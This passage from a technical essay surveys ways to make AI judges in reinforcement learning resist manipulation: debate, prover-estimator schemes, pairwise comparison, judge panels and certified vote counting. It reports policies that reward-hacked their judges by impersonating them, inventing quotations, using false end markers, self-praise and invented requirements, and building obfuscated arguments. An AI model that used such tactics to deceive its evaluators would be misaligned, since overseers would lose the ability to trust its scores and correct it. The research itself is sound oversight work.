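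This experiment does test restriction, because the judge saw only what the debaters revealed, but nobody was rewarding an agent for drawing the digits. A policy in training, however, writes the text that its critic will quote, and it may learn to spread a weakness so thinly that no quotation exposes it. Ought found that even without such training, praise can be spread through a whole film review without appearing in any one sentence. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a related problem from debates between people. Every claim on one side was true, but the claims were misleading together, so the opponent had no false claim to attack. Their remedy was to let the debaters also argue about whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. With a story, that could mean asking the judge for an overall impression again.

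### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent can only point out flaws it can find. In the same 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano raised what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. In debates about physics questions, the dishonest side could often build a long argument that both sides knew contained an error, though neither knew where.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime although nobody has made its factors public. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot tell which. If it could always tell, it could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

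Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for a dishonest debater. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, uses it to support the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

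The judge sees nearly the same thing whether the argument is honest or not, because almost every step it checks is sound. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 20 steps at random finds the flaw only 2% of the time. Rejecting all long arguments would also reject honest ones that depend on many steps. Two of the honest arguments in the physics debates already had about 30 parts each when less than half of the detail was filled in.

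This objection is less serious for a story, because the opponent can read every word and can find a contradiction between two scenes. It matters more for an essay with a long technical argument or advice whose consequences are hard to work out.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only moderate computation, even if the dishonest side uses far more. The drawback is that debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge.

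*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. One agent, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, earning a reward if it is right. The process repeats with that subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

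Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is too low by only 0.1 and the prover gets little reward. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so obfuscation no longer benefits the prover.

An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

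probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

for some modest number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning the majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps and all of them must hold, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed to produce a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ multiplied by itself once for each level of the argument. With three levels, that is about 64 debates for ρ = 4 and 1,000 for ρ = 10.

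An unstable argument from the prover tends to lose even when its conclusion is true, because the judge cannot tell it from a false argument of the same form. The guarantee against false arguments does not depend on stability. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability. The estimator may also need much more computation than the prover. The proof allows for a factor of 2^(3n), where n is the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

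For writing, the stability condition favours work with many independent strengths. An essay that gives ten separate reasons for its conclusion can still be convincing when two of them are in doubt. A mystery whose ten clues must all fit the solution fails if two are in doubt, and so does Aristotle's ideal plot, in which removing any incident disturbs the whole. Debate of this kind might therefore undervalue some of the most tightly constructed stories.

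### Training a policy against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports on training a policy with a simple form of debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems so that they could compare the judge's verdicts with the true answers. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

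The same policy learned to play both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic read it and argued against it. The judge then read the problem, the whole solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. For comparison, the researchers trained one policy with a judge that read only the problem and the solution, and another with the true answers.

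| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | What happened after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution | 0.726 | Accuracy fell while rewards kept rising |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 0.747 | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 0.773 | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers, but the improvement was only two percentage points. These figures come from four runs with debate, three with the judge alone and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up as training with debate continued. Without true answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

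Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. To keep training with two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Both changes could delay reward hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. But they do not readily explain the higher peak, and the policies also behaved differently. Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments in which it impersonated the judge or an approving opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such comments. One gave a wrong answer and then added that the opponent "can't find flaws". Solvers trained with a critic did not do this, though they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

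Some critiques worked as the theory of debate intends. In one case, the solver claimed an expression reached its minimum at a value the variables could not produce. The critic pointed to that step in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked it and rejected the answer.

But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that accuracy collapsed as a result. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented the collapse, but critics still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. At 150 words they became more aggressive. Telling the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it received more reward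 for attacking them.

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them even though it could check them against the full solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy, almost to the level that debate achieved with the stronger judge.

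### What the word limit restricted

The word limit applied only to the critique, and the judge still read the whole solution. The experiment therefore suggests that giving the judge extra text can protect it from manipulation if that text is short. It doesn't show that a judge can manage with less of the output. When Kenton and colleagues restricted the solution itself, by having the solver write numbered steps of limited length without a critic, peak accuracy was lower and the policy eventually exploited the judge more severely.

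Even a short critique gives the critic a way to influence the judge, and the length limit also restricts what an honest critic can say. In a hundred words, a critic can quote two sentences about a drawer and say that they conflict, but it may not be able to explain why the middle third of a novel drags. In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, and the critic improved only slowly. Another critic learned to classify solutions correctly when it gave the verdict itself, so at least part of the difficulty was in convincing the judge.

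According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others also improved the solver's accuracy, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think the results may have differed because that experiment used easier problems, which the policy could mostly solve before training.

With mathematics, the judge could also protect itself by working out the answer and ignoring both sides, which it could not do with an essay. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to detect when there is no objective answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines this danger by keeping the facts and conclusion of each debate turn fixed and varying only the style of reasoning that connects them. A critic that quotes accurately could still sway a judge of fiction through its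 style of reasoning.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose future work on open-ended tasks, using a stronger judge that is kept out of training as a proxy for the truth. This would catch exploits that work only on the weaker judge, but it could miss those that work on both, like the self-praising refusals that fooled GPT-4.1.

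## Comparing outputs instead of scoring them

Like a critic, a second output can give the judge something to weigh against the policy's text. The judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The comparison is meant to cancel out whatever the answers have in common, including any manipulation.

### When manipulation cancels

Suppose the judge's score for an output x is its quality plus any undeserved points from manipulation:

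J(x) = q(x) + m(x)

If comparing two outputs amounts to subtracting their scores, then

J(x) − J(y) = [q(x) − q(y)] + [m(x) − m(y)]

Comparing two outputs cancels the effect of manipulation only if it raises both scores by the same amount. Suppose output x deserves 7 points and output y deserves 6. If flattery adds 2 points to each, the scores are 9 and 8, and x still wins. If flattery adds 2 points to x and 4 to y, the scores are 9 and 10, and the worse output wins.

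Training works against that condition. If one of eight equally good drafts of a story ends with a flourish that the judge likes, that draft wins all seven of its comparisons, so training makes the flourish more common. Once every draft has the flourish, it no longer affects the comparisons, but a draft without it would lose, so training doesn't push the policy to drop it. Among equally good drafts, only one with a stronger flourish would then have an advantage.

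GRPO already performs this subtraction on ordinary scores. An answer's reward minus the group average equals the average of its differences from every answer in the group, including a difference of zero from itself. Comparison can therefore add protection only if it does more than subtract. The judge might reach better verdicts by reading two outputs side by side, or recording only which output wins, and not by how much, might limit what one output can gain.

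### Breaking ties

Side-by-side reading can reveal differences that scores miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. Only about 26% of the variation in scores was between responses to the same prompt, and the rest was between prompts. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes the variation between prompts, but manipulation usually affects individual responses, so its effect remains.

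Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. The judge's share of the possible improvement over random choice, called recovery, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the scores had tied but one response was better according to the reference labels, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised the overall figures. In stricter tests with four responses, comparing every pair did worse than scoring. Landesberg did not train a policy.

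When two outputs are equally good, however, a judge that avoids ties has to decide on some other basis. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight models judge how well responses followed formatting instructions. A program confirmed that both responses in each pair followed every instruction, but one was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. When the judges scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, but they declared only 2% to 7% tied when comparing them directly.

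They also took pairs of existing responses, found which one each judge preferred, and had a language model add one of the three features to the other response. This reversed about 35% of preferences in direct comparisons but only 9% when the judge scored the responses separately.

| Added feature | Preferences reversed, direct comparison | Preferences reversed, separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
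| Wordiness | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Some rewrites may have improved the responses, but both methods judged the same rewrites, so any improvement does not easily explain the gap between the methods. The results cover only three features, and the judges are older models.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports results that fit the same pattern. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o's judgments matched people's 69% of the time when it compared responses and 52% when it scored them. On pairs in which the worse response was built to look better, scoring was more accurate than comparing, by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o mini but only 2 for GPT-4o. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined, the judge's explanation correctly described the worse response's weaknesses, but the judge still chose that response. Having GPT-4o mini analyse each response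 separately before comparing them raised its accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 68% to 78%, about the same as scoring.

Close comparisons are also unstable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, and for one pair the figure was 56%. When the models scored the responses separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between paired responses was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Turning off random sampling reduced the disagreement to 2.8% and 7.9% for the two models. Random reversals mostly slow training. The greater danger is that when a judge has no firm preference, its verdict is easy to change, and a policy can learn how to change it.

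Comparison is not always subtraction, either. If a judge subtracted fixed scores, then preferring A to B and B to C would mean preferring A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found that two Llama 3 judges broke this rule in 7.6% and 10.8% of cases. A more realistic formula therefore needs another term:

preference for x over y = [q(x) − q(y)] + [m(x) − m(y)] + c(x, y)

Here c(x, y) is any effect that arises only from reading the two outputs together. A policy can exploit this term by writing text that makes the other output look worse.

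### Training with comparisons

A further experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* rewarded each output by the share of comparisons it won against the others in its group. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs, and the reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking.

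The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on harder technical prompts in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It used false end markers and self-praise, like the policy that deceived the scoring judges. It also invented requirements that its output met and the rival output did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and mark the rival output down. Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

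Comparison did no better in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and gave the one it preferred a reward of 1 and the other 0. They hoped a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the policy exploited the judge faster than in a run that used scores and the same number of judgments. This was a preliminary test without separate validation problems.

Part of the problem may be that many pairs have no right winner. If 70% of solutions are correct and each is independent of the other, both are right or both are wrong in 58% of pairs. The reward in those pairs has to depend on something other than correctness. Two stories are less likely to be exactly equal in quality, but many pairs will be close.

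The most favourable result for comparison comes from creative writing. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy by comparing each output with another chosen at random from the same group. An output earned 1 if it won every vote and −1 otherwise. They trained a second policy with an ordinary reward model, which gave each output a single score. According to Jia and colleagues, policies trained with such scores often add long explanations of how well their writing meets the request, even when it does not. The policy trained by comparison improved consistently and was more resistant to reward hacking.

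The two judges differed in more than format, though. Jia and colleagues had trained the comparing judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, specifically on writing, and it wrote out principles and a critique before deciding. This reasoning may explain much of the improvement.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation, changed the reward format while keeping the same judge. When a policy maximised a reward model's scores, its images drifted towards a dark style. The researchers then used the same scores only to decide which image in each pair won, and rewarded each image for its share of wins. This substantially reduced the drift.

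Cancellation cannot explain the improvement, because GRPO subtracts the average either way. A likelier reason is that counting wins limits the effect of one very high score. In this invented group, answer D gains 12 points from manipulation:

| Answer | Quality | Score | Advantage from scores | Share of wins | Advantage from wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | −0.78 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 6 | 6 | −0.57 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
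| C | 7 | 7 | −0.36 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| D | 5 | 17 | 1.71 | 1 | 1.34 |

With scores, D raises the average so much that training discourages even C, the best answer. Counting wins reduces the damage because training then encourages C, but training still encourages D most, so the incentive to manipulate remains.

### Showing only the passages that differ

None of these methods restricts what the judge sees. A designer could do that by deleting everything that two outputs share and showing only the differences. If quality is a sum of local scores, this loses nothing, because the shared parts add the same amount to both totals:

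Q(x) − Q(y) = the sum of sᵢ(xᵢ) − sᵢ(yᵢ) over the parts that differ

When quality depends on the whole output, the deleted text may decide which version is better. Suppose two versions of the drawer story both open with a letter in the drawer, but one ends with a letter and the other with a revolver. A program that removes the shared text leaves only "letter" and "revolver", so the judge has to guess without seeing the opening that makes the difference matter.

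Two stories written independently share hardly any sentences, so a program that removes shared sentences would remove almost nothing. A model would have to decide which differences to report, and it could be misled like any other intermediary.

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to create training examples for a judge. A model read both responses, listed their differences with quotations, and marked each as material or immaterial. It then wrote the criteria for judging from only the prompt and this list. Hiding the responses at this stage was meant to stop it from inventing criteria to justify a preference it had already formed. The full responses were shown again for the verdict, and the finished judge sees them throughout.

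The trained judge, with eight billion parameters, averaged 81.1% on two tests of agreement with known preferences, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o. Its definition of a material difference suits factual answers better than fiction. A difference counts if it affects factual correctness, sound reasoning or an explicit requirement, but stylistic variation doesn't count unless the prompt calls for it. A list of such differences might include a contradiction between two scenes, but it would probably leave out pacing and prose quality.

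### Comparing with a fixed reference

A designer can also compare every output with the same reference text. The judge still reads the whole output, so holistic differences remain visible and no editing is needed. But the amount of manipulation in the reference is fixed, so the policy gains from any manipulation it adds. In the subtraction formula, a fixed reference subtracts the same number from every score, which has no effect in GRPO.

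A reference output can still help a judge use more of its scale. *QUEST* (2026), a project to train research agents, first scored reports against lists of criteria, and about half received nearly full marks. It then had the judge decide whether each report won, tied or lost against one by a stronger model, and the trained model's reports lost almost every time. Neither method was useful for training, and the project eventually adopted a different form of pairwise scoring.

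*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) argues that a reference also limits over-optimisation, because the probability of winning levels off once an output is clearly better than the reference. If that probability follows the usual logistic curve, raising an output's lead from 0 to 1 point increases its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, while going from 4 to 5 points adds only about one percentage point. This limits the gain from real improvement as well as from manipulation. GRPO could also undo much of the effect, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences when the answers are all near the top of the curve.

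The choice of reference matters more for writing than for arithmetic. *Writing-RL* (2025) compares long-form writing with a high-quality example and places the policy's text second, because judges tend to favour whichever text comes first. But good stories can differ in almost every respect, so a judge may penalise one for not resembling the example. Similarly, when Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a human-written summary, it began to reject correct sentences.

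### Comparing an output with an edited copy

Comparing two texts is most likely to cancel out manipulation when they are nearly identical. An editor could change one passage of a story and have the judge choose between the two versions. Any flattery or polished layout elsewhere would appear in both. If a drawer in the story holds a letter at the start and a revolver at the end, the editor could change the revolver to a letter. A judge that read both versions in full could see that the edit fixed the inconsistency, but one that saw only the altered passage would have to guess.

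A designer could deduct marks whenever the judge preferred the edited copy. This would measure whether a story has faults that a small edit can fix, not how good it is. A dull story with no loose ends might lose no marks, and no small edit can fix a slow middle third. Text that appears in both copies can also distort the comparison. For example, a note claiming that the revolver is a deliberate symbol might persuade the judge to prefer the faulty version.

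The policy can't be the editor, because it could protect its score by proposing only bad edits. A program could delete or swap sentences, but it would rarely make the one change that matters. A model could look for useful edits, but, like a critic in a debate, it would have to read the whole story and find the fault.

Researchers can also use edited copies to measure how much a flourish affects the judge's evaluation, as Reber and colleagues do with double rewriting. They say the method extends to judges that compare two responses. They also found that removing a feature from texts that have it can have a very different effect from adding it to texts that lack it, so a single average can mislead.

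Suppose a flourish adds 4 points to stories with weak endings and nothing to stories with strong ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Subtracting the average of 2 points from every story with a flourish leaves the weak ones 2 points too high and the strong ones 2 points too low. The policy could still raise its score by adding the flourish to stories with weak endings.

The designer could instead subtract the effect measured for each story. If x′ is the copy without the flourish, the corrected score is

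J(x) − [J(x) − J(x′)] = J(x′)

This is the judge's score for the edited copy, so the original no longer affects the result. The method now amounts to rewriting the text before judging it, and it has the same drawbacks as any other rewrite.

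## Panels of judges that each see a different part

A designer can also use several judges and average their scores. If the judges make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel, and a policy that fools one judge raises its average score only a little. Showing each judge a different part of the output might limit manipulation further, since a single passage could then influence only one judge. How much either design helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistake.

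### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose J judges score the same output. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation p. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of pσ², so

variance of the average error = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)pσ²] ÷ J² = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)p] ÷ J

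If the errors were independent, p would be 0 and the variance would be σ² ÷ J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the real panel's:

effective number = J ÷ [1 + (J − 1)p]

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. The effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 in this case.

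Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven families were. The models judged how one sentence relates to another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors.

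Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference, but having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing models from different developers helped little, since each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. When the judges chose the better of two responses, the panel counted as 1.99 independent judges. Some of the correlation probably comes from hard items, because Kohli estimated that ten people would count as only four to six independent judges.

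A much larger panel did no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges counted as between 1.97 and 2.23 on similar tasks. In panels of five or seven, carefully replacing at most two judges raised a different measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy. The replaced judges were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated one another.

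Most of these tasks have a short list of possible answers, and open-ended judging might differ, but the limited evidence suggests that judges' errors coincide there too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 mistakes that one judge made on a health benchmark. Three other judges repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In the experiment with judges that answer first, a strict panel of three still accepted 55% of the policy's errors.

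An average correlation can also understate the risk that every judge fails at once. In tests of 67 models on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that estimates of this risk based on pairwise correlations were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. The models were answering questions rather than judging, but a policy in training would benefit most when all its judges fail together.

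### Errors that the scores cannot reveal

Designers sometimes treat disagreement between judges as a warning that a score is unreliable. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026), Afrin and Shihab prove that it cannot warn of shared error. If an output has quality q and judge j makes an error eⱼ, then for any number h

score = q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

Three judges might give a story 8, 8 and 9. The story might deserve about 8, or it might deserve 5 and all three judges overrate it by 3 or 4 points. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases, so finding out which is true requires evidence from outside the panel.

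GRPO cancels errors that raise every answer to a prompt equally, so the damage comes from shared errors that favour some answers over others. Afrin and Shihab work out how much a policy could gain from these by producing K candidates and keeping the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the panel's average error, and extreme errors are no more common than on a normal curve, then on average

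overstatement of the chosen candidate ≤ √(2v × log K)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the formula leaves out any overrating that all the candidates share. In units of one judge's standard deviation, the limits are:

| Panel | Effective number | Limit with 8 candidates | Limit with 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.04 | 3.33 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.52 | 2.48 |
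| Nine independent judges | 9 | 0.68 | 1.11 |

Searching 32 times as many candidates raises the limit by only 63%, but using the nine correlated judges lowers it by only a quarter. The theorem also assumes that the pattern of errors stays the same throughout the search, whereas training changes which outputs the policy writes. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that learn from earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centred on zero given everything seen so far. They say this condition can fail in full training.

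Their own experiments showed a modest benefit. Four judges counted as about 1.5 independent judges. In another test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 word problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, and the panel chose a correct answer for 10% of all 120. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge. No method of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average.

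Outside evidence is hardest to find for open-ended work. If a stronger judge stands in for true quality, its mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares. Using two stand-ins with unrelated mistakes would solve this problem in theory. When the researchers tried this with two judges from different families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on word problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor measure of quality there.

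### Whether separate views make errors independent

Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of competent, independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors are rarely independent in this way because their votes depend on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not help. A panel of AI judges that all read the same essay has the same problem, and the policy being judged wrote the essay they use as evidence.

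Giving each judge a different part removes this common cause, but judges with similar training still tend to have similar weaknesses. A phrase that sways one judge in paragraph 3 may sway another in paragraph 30. Using a different model for each part might reduce the correlation a little, but the evidence from mixed panels is discouraging.

Giving judges new evidence can help much more than dividing the same evidence differently. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models judge factual claims, some with an altered number or name. When a number was wrong, all three accepted the same false claim 3.13 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When a name was wrong, they did so 18.13 times as often. When the same judges were given a trusted reference for each claim, all three never accepted the same false claim. Dividing an essay among judges reduces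 the evidence each one has without improving it, and a new story has no trusted reference to give them.

### Votes that a few bad parts cannot change

In some settings, however, dividing the input provides protection that researchers can prove. The method is to split the input into parts, have a model give a verdict on each part separately, and take the verdict with the most votes. If an attacker controls t of the votes, each of them can at worst move from the leading verdict to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The result is therefore safe if

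votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > 2t

For example, suppose ten judges vote 8 to 2. An attacker who controls two votes can reduce this to 6 to 4, but the leader still wins. An attacker who controls three can force a tie. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes and however much they know about the judges, because it depends only on counting votes.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) develops a version for images in which an attacker can alter one small square, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. In one design, the classifier sees one narrow column of the image at a time and votes once for each possible position. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 columns of width s. In an image 32 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches at most eight columns of width 4, so it cannot overturn a lead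 of more than 16 votes.

On one standard set of small images, this method classified 83.8% correctly and guaranteed a correct result for 57.6% against any 5-by-5 patch. On larger and more varied photographs, with a larger patch, it classified 44.6% correctly and guaranteed a correct result for 13.9%. A narrow column often contains too little to identify the object, so the classifier can abstain.

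*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to systems that answer questions from web pages. A model answers from each page separately, so one malicious page can corrupt only one answer. On multiple-choice questions with ten pages each, a small model answered 81% correctly. The method guaranteed a correct answer to 71% of the questions, whatever one malicious page contained. On questions that required a short written answer, the guarantee disappeared when half the pages were malicious.

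Later defences still depend on a majority of honest sources. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents that affect a model's internal activity in unusual ways, and its proof assumes that most documents are sound. Xiang and colleagues point out that when malicious pages outnumber useful ones, even a person could not find the right answer from the pages alone.

### When one policy writes every part

These guarantees hold only if the attacker controls just a few parts and each part contains enough for a verdict. A policy in training writes the whole output, so it could influence every vote. With ten judges, the number of votes it could influence, t, is 10. The lead would then have to exceed 20 votes, which is impossible with ten judges, so the guarantee offers no protection.

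Dividing the text can still block some kinds of manipulation. A note claiming that experts have checked the essay reaches only the judge whose part contains it. Framing that builds up over many pages, like the diffuse praise in Ought's film reviews, also loses much of its force. But a good story may build tension in the same way, and a panel that is immune to gradual persuasion will miss that tension too, with no way to tell the two apart.

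Counting votes can also make it harder for training to discover a local trigger. Suppose ten judges each read a tenth of an essay, an essay needs six votes to pass, and a poor one gets three on merit. The policy needs three more votes in the same essay for it to pass. If a phrase that always wins a vote appears independently in 2% of parts, it will appear in at least three of the seven remaining parts in only about 0.026% of essays. With 256 essays per training step, a poor essay would pass this way about once every 15 steps. Averaging the ten scores would remove this protection, because every copy of the phrase would raise the reward slightly.

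Habits of style do not appear independently in each part. If 2% of poor essays have a confident tone throughout, and that tone persuades every judge, about five in every 256 will pass. That is well above the threshold of 1.92 per step in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. Headings, flattery and invented sources can also recur in every part. A divided panel is therefore more useful against manipulation that appears in one place or needs the whole text to work than against a trick that works in any part.

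### When no part is enough for a verdict

The other requirement fails for many qualities that depend on the whole output. Judges that see only the opening or only the ending of the drawer story have to guess, and a majority vote of 99 guessing judges is still right only half the time. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single page could answer and left questions that combine information from several pages to future work.

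Partial views can mislead. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks in which all agents share some facts that favour a wrong option, while the facts that point to the right one are divided among them. In one task, a group must choose where to evacuate. The shared facts make a town across a bridge look attractive, but one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water.

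Across 15 models, agents with divided facts chose correctly only 8% to 22% of the time before discussion, so a majority vote would usually have picked the wrong answer. Discussion raised average accuracy to 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The researchers selected most of the tasks because partial information misled an earlier model, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary writing. The agents could use the missing facts once someone mentioned them, but they rarely asked what the others knew. More structured communication helped substantially, which is a reason to have judges report facts to a combiner instead of voting.

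### Overlapping and random views

Showing each judge more of the output makes it more likely that a judge sees the passages that need to be judged together, but it also gives a bad passage more chances to influence the panel. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines retrieved documents by considering many overlapping groups of them, and its guarantee requires more than half of the groups to contain no malicious document. Suppose two of ten documents are malicious. Of the 45 possible pairs, 28 contain neither malicious document (62%), which meets the condition, but only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three do (47%), which is too few.

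*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit of this kind for corrupted training data. Under the conjecture, if a learner needs at least n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N ÷ n bad examples in a training set of N. If the same holds for judging, a verdict that needs 4 of an essay's 40 paragraphs could stay correct with at most about ten bad ones, and a verdict that needs all 40 with at most about one, ignoring constant factors.

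The same ratio limits the effective number of judges. If each of N paragraphs causes an independent error of the same typical size, and each judge averages the errors in the n paragraphs it reads, then the correlation between two judges' errors equals the share of their paragraphs that they have in common. When each judge's paragraphs are chosen at random, this share averages n ÷ N, so the effective number cannot exceed N ÷ n, however many judges there are. Ten judges who divide 40 paragraphs into separate groups of four count as 10 independent judges. Ten judges who each read four random paragraphs count as about 5.3, and a hundred count as about 9.2.

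For an essay of 40 paragraphs, the choice is:

| Paragraphs in each view | Highest effective number of judges | Random views that contain a given pair of paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | None |
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 130 |
| 20 | 2 | About 1 in 4 |
| 40 | 1 | All |

These figures are optimistic, because they leave out the weaknesses that the judges share.

Planned overlap can improve a guarantee slightly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compared overlapping and separate groups of training data as a defence for image classifiers when some of that data is corrupted. With ten separate groups, a bad example can turn one vote in ten from the leader to the runner-up. With 20 overlapping groups of the same size, it affects two votes in 20, the same share. But if one of those votes had already gone to the runner-up,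 the attacker gains nothing by controlling it, so the lead falls by half as much. Overlap raised the share of images with a guaranteed correct result by at most 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

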